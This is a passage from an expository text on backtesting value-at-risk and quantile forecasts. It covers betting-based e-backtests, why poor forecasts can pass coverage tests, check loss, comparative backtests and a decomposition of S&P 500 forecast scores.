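*Bet on Features* (Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues, 2026) compared the three approaches on simulated shop sales, using correct forecasts at 99 quantile levels. The test that required an exact hit rate raised too many false alarms when typical sales were below one a day, but it worked when they were around 400 a day because ties were then so rare. The pair of one-sided tests remained valid in both cases.

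### Testing every week

Significance levels apply to a single test at a time fixed in advance. A risk manager who tests every Friday and stops at the first rejection has many chances to reject valid forecasts. If the test statistic is approximately normal, 50 equally spaced tests on the accumulating data at $\gamma$ = 5% produce a false alarm about 32% of the time. If testing continues indefinitely, a false alarm is certain, because the standardised hit count of a valid forecast eventually exceeds any fixed threshold.

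Antonov and colleagues belong to a recent line of work that replaces the p-value with a bet. The tester starts with imaginary wealth of 1 and bets against the forecasts. After each outcome, wealth $M$ changes according to

$$M_t=M_{t-1}\big[1+\lambda_t\,(I_t-\alpha)\big].$$

The tester must choose the stake $\lambda_t$ before seeing the outcome. Wealth grows after a hit if the stake is positive, and after a non-hit if it is negative. The stake must lie between $-1/(1-\alpha)$ and $1/\alpha$ so that wealth never falls below zero.

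If the probability of a hit is $\alpha$, the expected value of $I_t-\alpha$ is zero and every bet is fair. The tester rejects the forecasts when wealth reaches $1/\gamma$, which is 20 for $\gamma$ = 5%. If the tester stops betting at that point, expected wealth stays at 1 because the bets are fair. If wealth reaches $1/\gamma$ with probability $P$, expected wealth is at least $P/\gamma$, so $P$, the probability of a false alarm, cannot exceed $\gamma$. This result, known as Ville's inequality, holds however often the tester checks, even in a short series.

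### Working a bet

Suppose the baker's forecasts have $\alpha$ = 5% and the tester suspects a true hit rate of $p$ = 10%. The stake that makes wealth grow fastest if the suspicion is right is

$$\lambda=\frac{p-\alpha}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}=\frac{0.05}{0.0475}=\frac{20}{19} .$$

A hit then multiplies wealth by $p/\alpha=2$, and a non-hit multiplies it by $(1-p)/(1-\alpha)=18/19$. Five hits in a row would take wealth from 1 to 32 and lead to rejection within a week. With a true hit rate of 10%, the logarithm of wealth grows each day by an average of

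$$0.1\ln2+0.9\ln\frac{18}{19}=0.0207 .$$

Log wealth must grow by $\ln 20=3.00$ for wealth to reach 20, which takes roughly 145 observations. The average wait is somewhat longer because the final hit usually takes wealth past 20. If the forecasts are valid, log wealth changes by an average of –0.0167 a day, and typical wealth is below 0.02 after 250 days.

This bet is closely related to Kupiec's test. After $T$ days with $x$ hits, wealth is

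$$M_T=\frac{p^x(1-p)^{T-x}}{\alpha^x(1-\alpha)^{T-x}},$$

which is a likelihood ratio. Kupiec's test picks the $p$ that fits best after seeing the data and rejects when the ratio reaches 6.8. The bettor fixes $p$ beforehand and waits for 20. On day 250 the bettor needs 23 hits to reject, whereas Kupiec's test needs 20. That is the cost of being free to reject on any earlier day.

A poor choice of $p$ can also delay or prevent rejection. If the true hit rate is 7%, the logarithm of wealth under the bet on 10% falls slightly on average, and about a quarter of the time wealth never reaches 20. With the best stake against 7%, wealth reaches 20 in about 800 days. A tester without a specific suspicion can estimate $p$ from past hits and update the stake daily, since Ville's inequality holds for any stake that uses only earlier information. To guard against both too many and too few hits, the tester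 can divide the initial wealth equally between a bet in each direction and reject when the total reaches $1/\gamma$.

The stake can also depend on yesterday's result, which gives a betting version of Christoffersen's test. Antonov and colleagues simulated hits that had the right overall frequency but depended on the previous day's result. A bettor who ignored yesterday's result usually failed to reject within 1,460 days, while one who used it rejected quickly in most of the cases they tried.

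Betting also handles some of the earlier problems. It tests the forecasts as issued, so it needs no correction for estimation error, though a rejection doesn't show whether the model is poor or its parameters were poorly estimated. When outcomes are small counts, one bet can use outcomes strictly above the forecast and the opposite bet can use outcomes at or above it. With forecasts five days ahead, the tester can run a separate account for each of the five groups and reject when any account reaches $5/\gamma$.

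### E-backtests and the data they need

Wang, Wang and Ziegel developed this idea for bank regulation and called it e-backtesting. It uses an e-statistic, which is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the forecast does not understate risk. For VaR, the e-statistic is $I_t/\alpha$. The tester invests a fraction $u$ of wealth in it each day, which multiplies wealth by $1-u+uI_t/\alpha$. This is the bet above with $\lambda=u/\alpha$, and the worked example has $u=1/19$. The standard version is one-sided, so a bank that overstates its risk passes.

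Two betting rules set the fraction of wealth to bet at the value that would have made wealth grow fastest on past data. The first uses past hits, and the second uses how often past outcomes would have exceeded today's forecast. A third rule averages the wealth from the first two.

The main purpose of e-backtesting is to test expected shortfall. With VaR forecast $q_t$ and expected-shortfall forecast $s_t$, the e-statistic is

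$$e_t=\frac{\max(Y_t-q_t,0)}{\alpha\,(s_t-q_t)} .$$

It accounts for how far a loss exceeds VaR, which a hit indicator ignores. But it is still zero on every day without a hit, so wealth grows only on days with a hit.

*On E-Backtesting* (Oestmann and Dickhaus, September 2026) examines how much data this requires. Oestmann and Dickhaus simulated heavy-tailed losses and looked for the number of days needed to reject with a probability of 70%, 80% or 90%, up to 6,000 days, or about 24 years of trading. With $\alpha$ = 1% and a wealth threshold of 20, rejecting with 70% probability took 1,100 days when the forecasts put both VaR and expected shortfall at half their true values, 3,458 days at 70% of the true values, and more than 6,000 days at 80%.

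The hardest case was a forecaster who reported the right VaR but understated the average loss beyond it. At $\alpha$ = 0.1% and a threshold of 20, 6,000 days were not enough to detect the error, even when the forecast excess was one fortieth of the true one, because only six hits are expected in that time. Lower thresholds allow earlier detection, but they weaken the guarantee against false alarms. At 2.2, which the study also tried, Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm only to about 45%.

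Oestmann and Dickhaus also derived approximate lower bounds for the required sample size. These grow roughly in proportion to $1/\alpha$ and to the inverse square of the forecast's relative error. Their results concern expected shortfall, but the growth formula for a simple bet on hits leads to a similar conclusion. The table shows roughly how long wealth takes to reach 20 when the true hit rate is twice the intended rate and the bettor has guessed the true rate correctly.

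| Quantile level | True hit rate | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ = 5% | 10% | 145 |
| $\alpha$ = 1% | 2% | 770 |
| $\alpha$ = 0.1% | 0.2% | 7,700 |

Detection also depends on the betting rule. Oestmann and Dickhaus tested forecasts that were right on average but stayed constant while volatility changed. The standard rules, which use a long history, were slow to detect these forecasts and often failed to do so within 6,000 days when losses had heavy tails. In related cases, where the forecaster's volatility model left out part of the true dynamics, a rule using only the latest 50 observations rejected substantially more often.

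## Why poor forecasts can pass and good forecasts can fail

Worthless forecasts, like valid ones, can produce hits with the right frequency and no pattern. Suppose a baker draws a random number each evening, bakes nothing with probability 5% and bakes 1,000 loaves otherwise. The shop runs out on exactly the days when he bakes nothing, so the hits are independent and each has probability 5%. In *CAViaR*, Engle and Manganelli (2004) gave a version of this example for portfolio returns, in which a forecaster issues an enormous positive or negative number at random.

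The coverage tests reject this baker only as often as they reject a perfect forecaster. So does any other test that uses only the hits, however many lags it includes, because the hit series has exactly the distribution that valid forecasts would give it. This random forecaster is therefore a counterexample to Campbell's claim, mentioned in the first section, that a VaR is accurate if its hits are independent and have the right frequency.

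Anyone who looks at the forecasts can see the fault. Once the baker has decided, the probability of running out is 100% or 0%, never 5%. The DQ regression includes the forecast itself for this reason. Over 1,000 days with 50 hits, the forecast predicts every hit perfectly, so DQ equals 1,000, compared with a critical value of 16.8 at $\gamma$ = 1% with four lags.

Forecasts with random errors of ordinary size can also pass both tests. Suppose losses follow a standard normal distribution, and a forecaster should report the level that losses exceed with probability 5%. Instead, he tosses a coin each day and reports 2.33 on heads, which losses exceed with probability 1%, or 1.34 on tails, which they exceed with probability 9%. The hits are independent with probability 5%, yet the forecast is wrong every day. As Engle and Manganelli point out, any noise in a quantile estimate changes the probability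 of a hit given that estimate.

### Steering by the hits

A forecaster can also get the frequency right by adjusting the forecast after each hit. The simplest rule raises the forecast after a hit and lowers it slightly after a non-hit:

$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\beta\,(I_t-\alpha),\qquad \beta>0 .$$

Adding up these changes over $T$ days and rearranging gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}I_t-\alpha=\frac{q_{T+1}-q_1}{\beta T} .$$

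As long as the forecast stays within a fixed range, the right-hand side shrinks to zero and the hit rate approaches $\alpha$, whatever the outcomes are. The rule needs no model of demand or market risk. It responds the same way to a narrow miss as to a large one, and it doesn't account for how close an outcome came to the forecast without exceeding it.

Engle and Manganelli compared a smoothed version of this rule, which they call the adaptive model, with three models that also respond to the size of recent returns. They estimated 1% VaR for the S&P 500 on 2,892 days and tested it on the next 500. The adaptive model's hit rate in the test period was 1.2%, closer to 1% than the others' rates of 1.6% or 1.8%. But its average check loss, a measure of forecast accuracy explained below, was 7% to 11% higher than theirs in the estimation period, and it was the only one of the four that the DQ test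 rejected at $\gamma$ = 1%. Neither result is decisive, since the other models had more parameters to fit and the DQ p-value is based on only six hits. However, the adaptive model also had the highest loss and failed the DQ test for General Motors and IBM shares.

### What the tester knows

Forecasts can also pass because the tester has too little information. Suppose a tour coach stops near the bakery on a random half of days. Demand is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 8 loaves and a mean of 90 on coach days and 60 on other days. A baker without the coach timetable does best to bake 100 loaves every day. Demand exceeds 100 on 10% of coach days and almost never on other days, so the overall hit rate is 5%. Because the coach days are random, past sales don't help predict the next hit.

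This forecast is valid given only past sales, but it is wrong every day given the timetable. A tester who has only the sales record will therefore find no fault with it, while one who also has the timetable can run Kupiec's test separately on days with and without a coach. A year of 250 days has about 125 without a coach, and zero hits in 125 days gives $LR_{uc}$ = 12.8, with a p-value of 0.03%.

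Antonov and colleagues prove a general version of this for betting tests. Suppose the hit probability is $\alpha$ given what the tester knows, but not given some richer information. Every bet the tester can place is then fair, even though the forecasts are wrong. The probability of ever rejecting is at most $\gamma$, and the expected logarithm of wealth never rises above zero. The test is valid because it limits false alarms as intended, but more data doesn't help it detect the fault. A test with richer information has a stricter null hypothesis, so forecasts that are valid relative to the timetable and past sales together are also valid relative to past sales alone, but the reverse need not hold.

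They then looked for such faults in Chronos-2, a forecasting model with 120 million parameters that Amazon released for general use. The outcomes were daily sales at 1,115 stores of the Rossmann drugstore chain from January 2013 to July 2015. For each day, the model received the store's last 365 observations and 13 further variables, including promotions, school holidays and whether the day was a Saturday. It forecast sales one day ahead at 21 quantile levels, without training on these stores. The typical store had 391 forecasts to test.

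For each store and quantile level, the researchers ran several betting tests, each with different information, and rejected the forecasts when a test's wealth reached 20. At central quantile levels, tests of overall coverage rarely rejected, but tests that could bet differently on promotion days or Saturdays rejected far more often. Errors on different kinds of day must therefore have largely cancelled out in the overall coverage.

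Unlike the baker, Chronos-2 had the promotion and Saturday variables when it made its forecasts, so the tests exposed a failure to use available information, which is harder to excuse than not having it. The results for the 1,115 stores are not independent, since the stores share the same Saturdays and probably many of the same promotions. But valid forecasts would fail in at most about 5% of stores on average, however closely the stores are related.

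A test that used every variable sometimes rejected less often than one that used only the most relevant, because it first had to identify which variables mattered. It therefore helps to consider, before testing, which days or conditions the forecaster is most likely to have got wrong.

### Check loss

A coverage test treats all forecasts with the same hits alike, so comparing forecasters requires a measure that uses the forecasts and outcomes themselves. The standard one is the check loss,

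$$L(q,y)=(y-q)\,(I-\alpha),$$

where $I$ is 1 if $y>q$ and 0 otherwise. When the outcome exceeds the forecast, each unit of shortfall costs $1-\alpha$. When it does not, each unit of excess costs $\alpha$. For a 5% quantile, a missing loaf costs 0.95 and an unsold one 0.05, a ratio of 19 to 1. A baker who loses 19 times as much from a missed sale as from an unsold loaf should aim for exactly this quantile, and the check loss is then proportional to what the errors cost the shop.

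The table uses the week from the first section to compare the baker's forecasts with a plan to bake 90 loaves every day.

| Day | Loaves wanted | Baker's forecast | Check loss | Rival's forecast | Check loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 52 | 60 | 0.40 | 90 | 1.90 |
| Wednesday | 63 | 60 | 2.85 | 90 | 1.35 |
| Thursday | 41 | 62 | 1.05 | 90 | 2.45 |
| Friday | 70 | 75 | 0.25 | 90 | 1.00 |
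| Saturday | 88 | 95 | 0.35 | 90 | 0.10 |
| Total | | | 4.90 | | 6.80 |

The baker has one hit and the rival none, but the rival has the higher loss because of the bread left over from Tuesday to Friday. Five days prove nothing about either forecaster. Over many days, the average check loss favours the true quantile, because the derivative of the expected loss with respect to $q$ is

$$\frac{d}{dq}\,\mathrm E\,[L(q,Y)]=\alpha-\Pr(Y>q) .$$

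This is negative when the forecast is below the quantile, positive when it is above, and zero when the two are equal. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property consistent.

### More information, lower loss

The same argument works given any information set, and it leads to a result that Holzmann and Eulert proved in 2014 and Dimitriadis and Puke restate. Let $\mathcal G$ be a smaller information set contained in a larger one, $\mathcal F$, and let $q^{\mathcal G}$ and $q^{\mathcal F}$ be the correct quantiles given each. Someone who knows $\mathcal F$ could issue $q^{\mathcal G}$, but $q^{\mathcal F}$ minimises expected loss given $\mathcal F$. Averaging over everything in $\mathcal F$ gives

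$$\mathrm E\,[L(q^{\mathcal F},Y)]\le \mathrm E\,[L(q^{\mathcal G},Y)] ,$$

with equality only if the two forecasts are always the same. Among forecasters who use their own information perfectly, the one who knows more therefore has the lower expected loss, even though all of them pass tests based on what they all know.

The result doesn't cover forecasters who use their information badly. The next table compares four ways to forecast demand at the bakery with the coaches.

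| Forecast | Loaves baked | Hit rate | Average check loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the timetable correctly | 73 or 103 | 5% | 0.825 |
| Ignores the timetable | 100 | 5% | 1.452 |
| Uses the timetable but bakes five too few | 68 or 98 | 15.4% | 1.050 |
| Random | 0 or 1,000 | 5% | 47.500 |

The third forecast has three times the intended hit rate, typically 38 hits a year instead of 12 or 13, so Kupiec's test would almost certainly reject it. Yet its loss is 28% lower than that of the second forecast, which passes. But if the baker with the timetable baked ten loaves too few instead of five, the loss would rise to 2.016, and ignoring the timetable would be better. Failing a coverage test shows that a forecast can be improved, but it doesn't show that the forecast is worse than one that passes.

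### The case for comparative backtests

Nolde and Ziegel (2017), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, criticise the use of traditional backtests in bank regulation. These backtests take as their null hypothesis that the bank's forecasts are correct. Nolde and Ziegel object that such a test can't compare two forecasting methods and may not reward a bank for using more information. Passing the test also doesn't establish that the forecasts are correct, because forecasts can be wrong in too many ways for a tester to guarantee power against all of them. Their simulations show that ranking methods by their test statistics can produce unreasonable rankings.

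Their remedy is to add a comparative backtest, which sets the bank's forecasts against those of a standard method. On each day the tester calculates the difference in check loss,

$$d_t=L(q_t^{\text{bank}},Y_t)-L(q_t^{\text{standard}},Y_t),$$

and compares $\sqrt T\,\bar d/\hat\sigma$ with the normal distribution, where $\hat\sigma$ allows for dependence between days. This is the Diebold–Mariano test, named after the economists who proposed it in 1995. The bank's method can turn out significantly better, significantly worse or neither, which leads naturally to three zones like those of the Basel rules. Banks would then have a reason to look for more accurate methods, because better use of information lowers the expected loss.

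A supervisor still has good reason to keep an absolute test. A comparative test shows which of two forecasts is better, but both may be far too low. The loss has no natural pass mark, because it depends on how volatile the portfolio was. Since capital requirements are a multiple of reported VaR, a bank whose VaR is too low will hold too little capital even if every competitor's forecasts are worse. Nolde and Ziegel therefore propose using comparative tests to supplement traditional backtests, whereas in 2016 Fissler and colleagues had suggested replacing them.

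Comparative tests also need plenty of data. *When Does Learning Improve Correlation Mixtures for Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall?* (He and Rachev, 2026) tested whether machine learning could improve on an equal mixture of two correlation estimates when forecasting risk for four portfolios. The evidence was inconclusive, even with 15 years of data (3,772 days) and a score that covers both VaR and expected shortfall. One year of 1% forecasts would rarely be enough to tell two competent methods apart.

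### Fourteen years of S&P 500 forecasts

Dimitriadis and Puke show how far coverage tests and check loss can disagree on real data. They used five methods to forecast the daily returns of S&P 500 futures from January 2008 to January 2022, making 3,617 one-day-ahead forecasts with each. The disagreement is clearest for three of the methods.

Historical simulation here uses the last 250 days, and the GARCH model uses daily returns. The HAR (heterogeneous autoregressive) model predicts volatility from its level over the past day, week and month, measured from prices at five-minute intervals. The GARCH and HAR models multiply their volatility forecasts by a normal quantile. Dimitriadis and Puke estimated both models' parameters on data from 2000 to 2007 and did not update them.

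| Quantile level and method | Hit rate | Kupiec, p-value | Christoffersen, p-value | DQ, p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, historical simulation | 1.3% | 13.7% | 14.9% | 0.2% |
| 1%, GARCH | 1.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| 1%, HAR | 2.3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 5%, historical simulation | 5.2% | 70.0% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 5%, GARCH | 5.4% | 26.6% | 54.3% | 6.6% |
| 5%, HAR | 5.4% | 29.8% | 58.8% | 19.0% |

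At the 1% level, historical simulation is the only one of the five methods to pass both coverage tests at $\gamma$ = 5%. But its average check loss is 5.114, compared with 4.089 for GARCH and 4.018 for HAR. Both differences from historical simulation are significant at the 1% level, while the difference between HAR and GARCH is not. HAR is the most accurate of the three but has the worst coverage.

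Historical simulation passes the coverage tests, but the evidence in its favor is weaker than its p-values suggest. Dimitriadis and Puke recast the tests as regressions, so their p-values differ from those of the likelihood ratio tests. Their results imply 48 hits where 36 were expected, for which Kupiec's original formula gives a p-value of 6.0%. They report a p-value of 2.4% for a one-sided binomial test, the kind behind the Basel zones. The DQ test, here based on the last four hits, rejects at $\gamma$ = 1%. Tests other than the two coverage tests would have given reason to doubt all three methods.

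At the 5% level, the conflict largely disappears. Historical simulation passes Kupiec's test easily, as rolling empirical quantiles tend to, but fails Christoffersen's. HAR and GARCH pass both. The clustering that a slow method produces is much easier to detect with about 190 hits than with 48, so it makes sense to test a bank's VaR method at 5% as well as at 1%, even if only the 1% figure matters for capital.

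HAR's own error is mainly in the far tail. If returns divided by forecast volatility were normal, the 2.3% hit rate at the 1% level would imply that the volatility forecasts should have been 17% higher, while the 5.4% hit rate at the 5% level would imply only 2%. A single error in the level of volatility can't explain both figures, so large losses must have been more common than under a normal distribution. Another model in the study used a t distribution, which has heavier tails, but its hit rate at the 1% level was still 2.0%, perhaps because its parameters were estimated on data from before the financial crisis.

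### Splitting the loss into three parts

To explain the disagreement, Dimitriadis and Puke split the average check loss, $S$, into three parts. They first fit a line $a+bq_t$ that turns the original forecasts into the best possible ones on the same data. Call the average loss of these recalibrated forecasts $S^C$. They then calculate $S^R$, the average loss from issuing the same number every day, the empirical quantile of the whole period. The original loss is

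$$S=\underbrace{(S-S^C)}_{\text{miscalibration}}-\underbrace{(S^R-S^C)}_{\text{discrimination}}+\underbrace{S^R}_{\text{uncertainty}} .$$

Miscalibration is the loss that recalibration would remove. Discrimination is how much the recalibrated forecasts improve on a constant forecast, so it measures how well they separate risky days from quiet ones. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes, so it is the same for every method. Neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative, because the possible lines include both the original forecasts ($a=0$, $b=1$) and any constant forecast ($b=0$).

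At the bakery, the forecast of 100 loaves every day has no miscalibration and no discrimination, so its loss equals the uncertainty, 1.452. The forecast that is always five loaves short is biased but informative, with a miscalibration of 0.225 and a discrimination of 0.627. Its loss is 0.225 − 0.627 + 1.452 = 1.050. Adding five loaves to each day's forecast would remove the miscalibration.

For the S&P 500 forecasts at the 1% level, the split is:

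| Method | Check loss | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 4.018 | 0.270 | 1.831 | 5.579 |
| GARCH | 4.089 | 0.148 | 1.638 | 5.579 |
| Historical simulation | 5.114 | 0.077 | 0.543 | 5.579 |

HAR fails because it has the highest miscalibration, but it also has the highest discrimination, at 33% of the uncertainty, compared with 29% for GARCH and 10% for historical simulation. The coverage tests respond to miscalibration and hardly at all to discrimination. Dimitriadis and Puke add that a nearly constant forecast is easier to calibrate than one that varies a great deal, which has many more opportunities to be wrong. Judging methods by calibration alone therefore favours those whose forecasts vary least.

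Comparing the parts of the score can also reveal differences that don't show in the total. In a second application, Dimitriadis and Puke compared forecasts of US inflation by professional forecasters and by consumers over 154 quarters. These were forecasts of the mean, scored by squared error. The total scores did not differ significantly (p = 28.4%), but the professionals had significantly better discrimination (p = 3.7%).

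A forecast with low miscalibration can still have faults, because the recalibration line uses only the forecast and can't correct a fault that depends on something else. Historical simulation has the lowest miscalibration at the 1% level, yet its past hits help to predict the next one, according to the DQ test. If a tester adds past hits or other variables to the recalibration, the miscalibration figure will include the loss from leaving them out of the forecast.

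### Correcting a known bias

A failed coverage test still matters. A bank that learns that losses exceed its 1% VaR on 2.3% of days can raise the VaR, and the split shows how much this would help. Recalibration would lower HAR's loss by 7%, from 4.02 to 3.75. It would lower historical simulation's loss by less than 2%, from 5.11 to 5.04, which is still 25% above the loss of the uncorrected HAR forecasts. Anyone with past forecasts and outcomes can estimate a correction for bias, but the correction cannot add information that the forecasts lack, so better discrimination requires a different model.

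These figures make recalibration look better than it would be in practice, because Dimitriadis and Puke fitted the line to the same days on which they measured the loss. A bank must estimate its correction from past data and hope that the bias persists. If it re-estimates the 1% quantile of losses relative to forecast volatility from one year of data, the true hit probability of the corrected forecasts will have a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points, compared with about 0.3 points for four years of data. The one-year correction would still usually improve on a hit rate of 2.3%, but the bank could easily end up with 0.5% or 1.6% instead of 1%.

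Dimitriadis and Puke see a serious shortcoming in bank regulation because it may label the best forecasts invalid and accept those of historical simulation. The first criticism is weaker than the second because HAR's uncorrected VaR was too low, and a bank that relied on it would have held too little capital. With a hit rate of 2.3%, the bank would typically have had five or six hits a year. Under the Basel table of 1996, that raises the capital multiplier from 3 to 3.4 or 3.5, an increase of 13% to 17%. This is close to the 17% correction calculated above for normal returns, so the penalty roughly offsets the bias. Historical simulation averaged 3.3 hits a year, which is in the green zone, so a bank using it would have had no incentive to switch to a method that responds to changes in risk.
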